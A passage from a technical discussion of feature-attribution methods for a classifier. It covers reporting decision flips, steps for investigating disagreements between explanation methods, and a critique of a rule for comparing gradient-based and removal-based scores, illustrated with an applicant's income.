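| 10. Known failure modes | Saturation for income, redundancy between ratings, a ripple for time |

The checklist is for scores that explain single predictions, so it doesn't cover whether a decision flipped. An audit like this one should also report the alternative values at which the decision flipped. A study of a whole dataset should also report the flip rate, the change in accuracy and the number of examples.

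Sarpong and Commey also set out steps for investigating a disagreement. The analyst checks that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, compares their reference values and definitions of removal, and measures any approximation error. The analyst should report a substantive disagreement only if all of these match. They add that a disagreement is informative about the model only if the methods share the same reference, path and way of altering the input.

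Taken literally, that rule seems too strict, because a gradient uses no reference and the rule would therefore dismiss every conflict between a gradient and a removal test. When both methods use the same output and displacement, the gap between gradient times displacement and the removal effect measures how far the model departs from a straight line over that distance. For the applicant's income, the gap of 3 shows that the classifier has a flat region and that the decision depends on staying in or near it.
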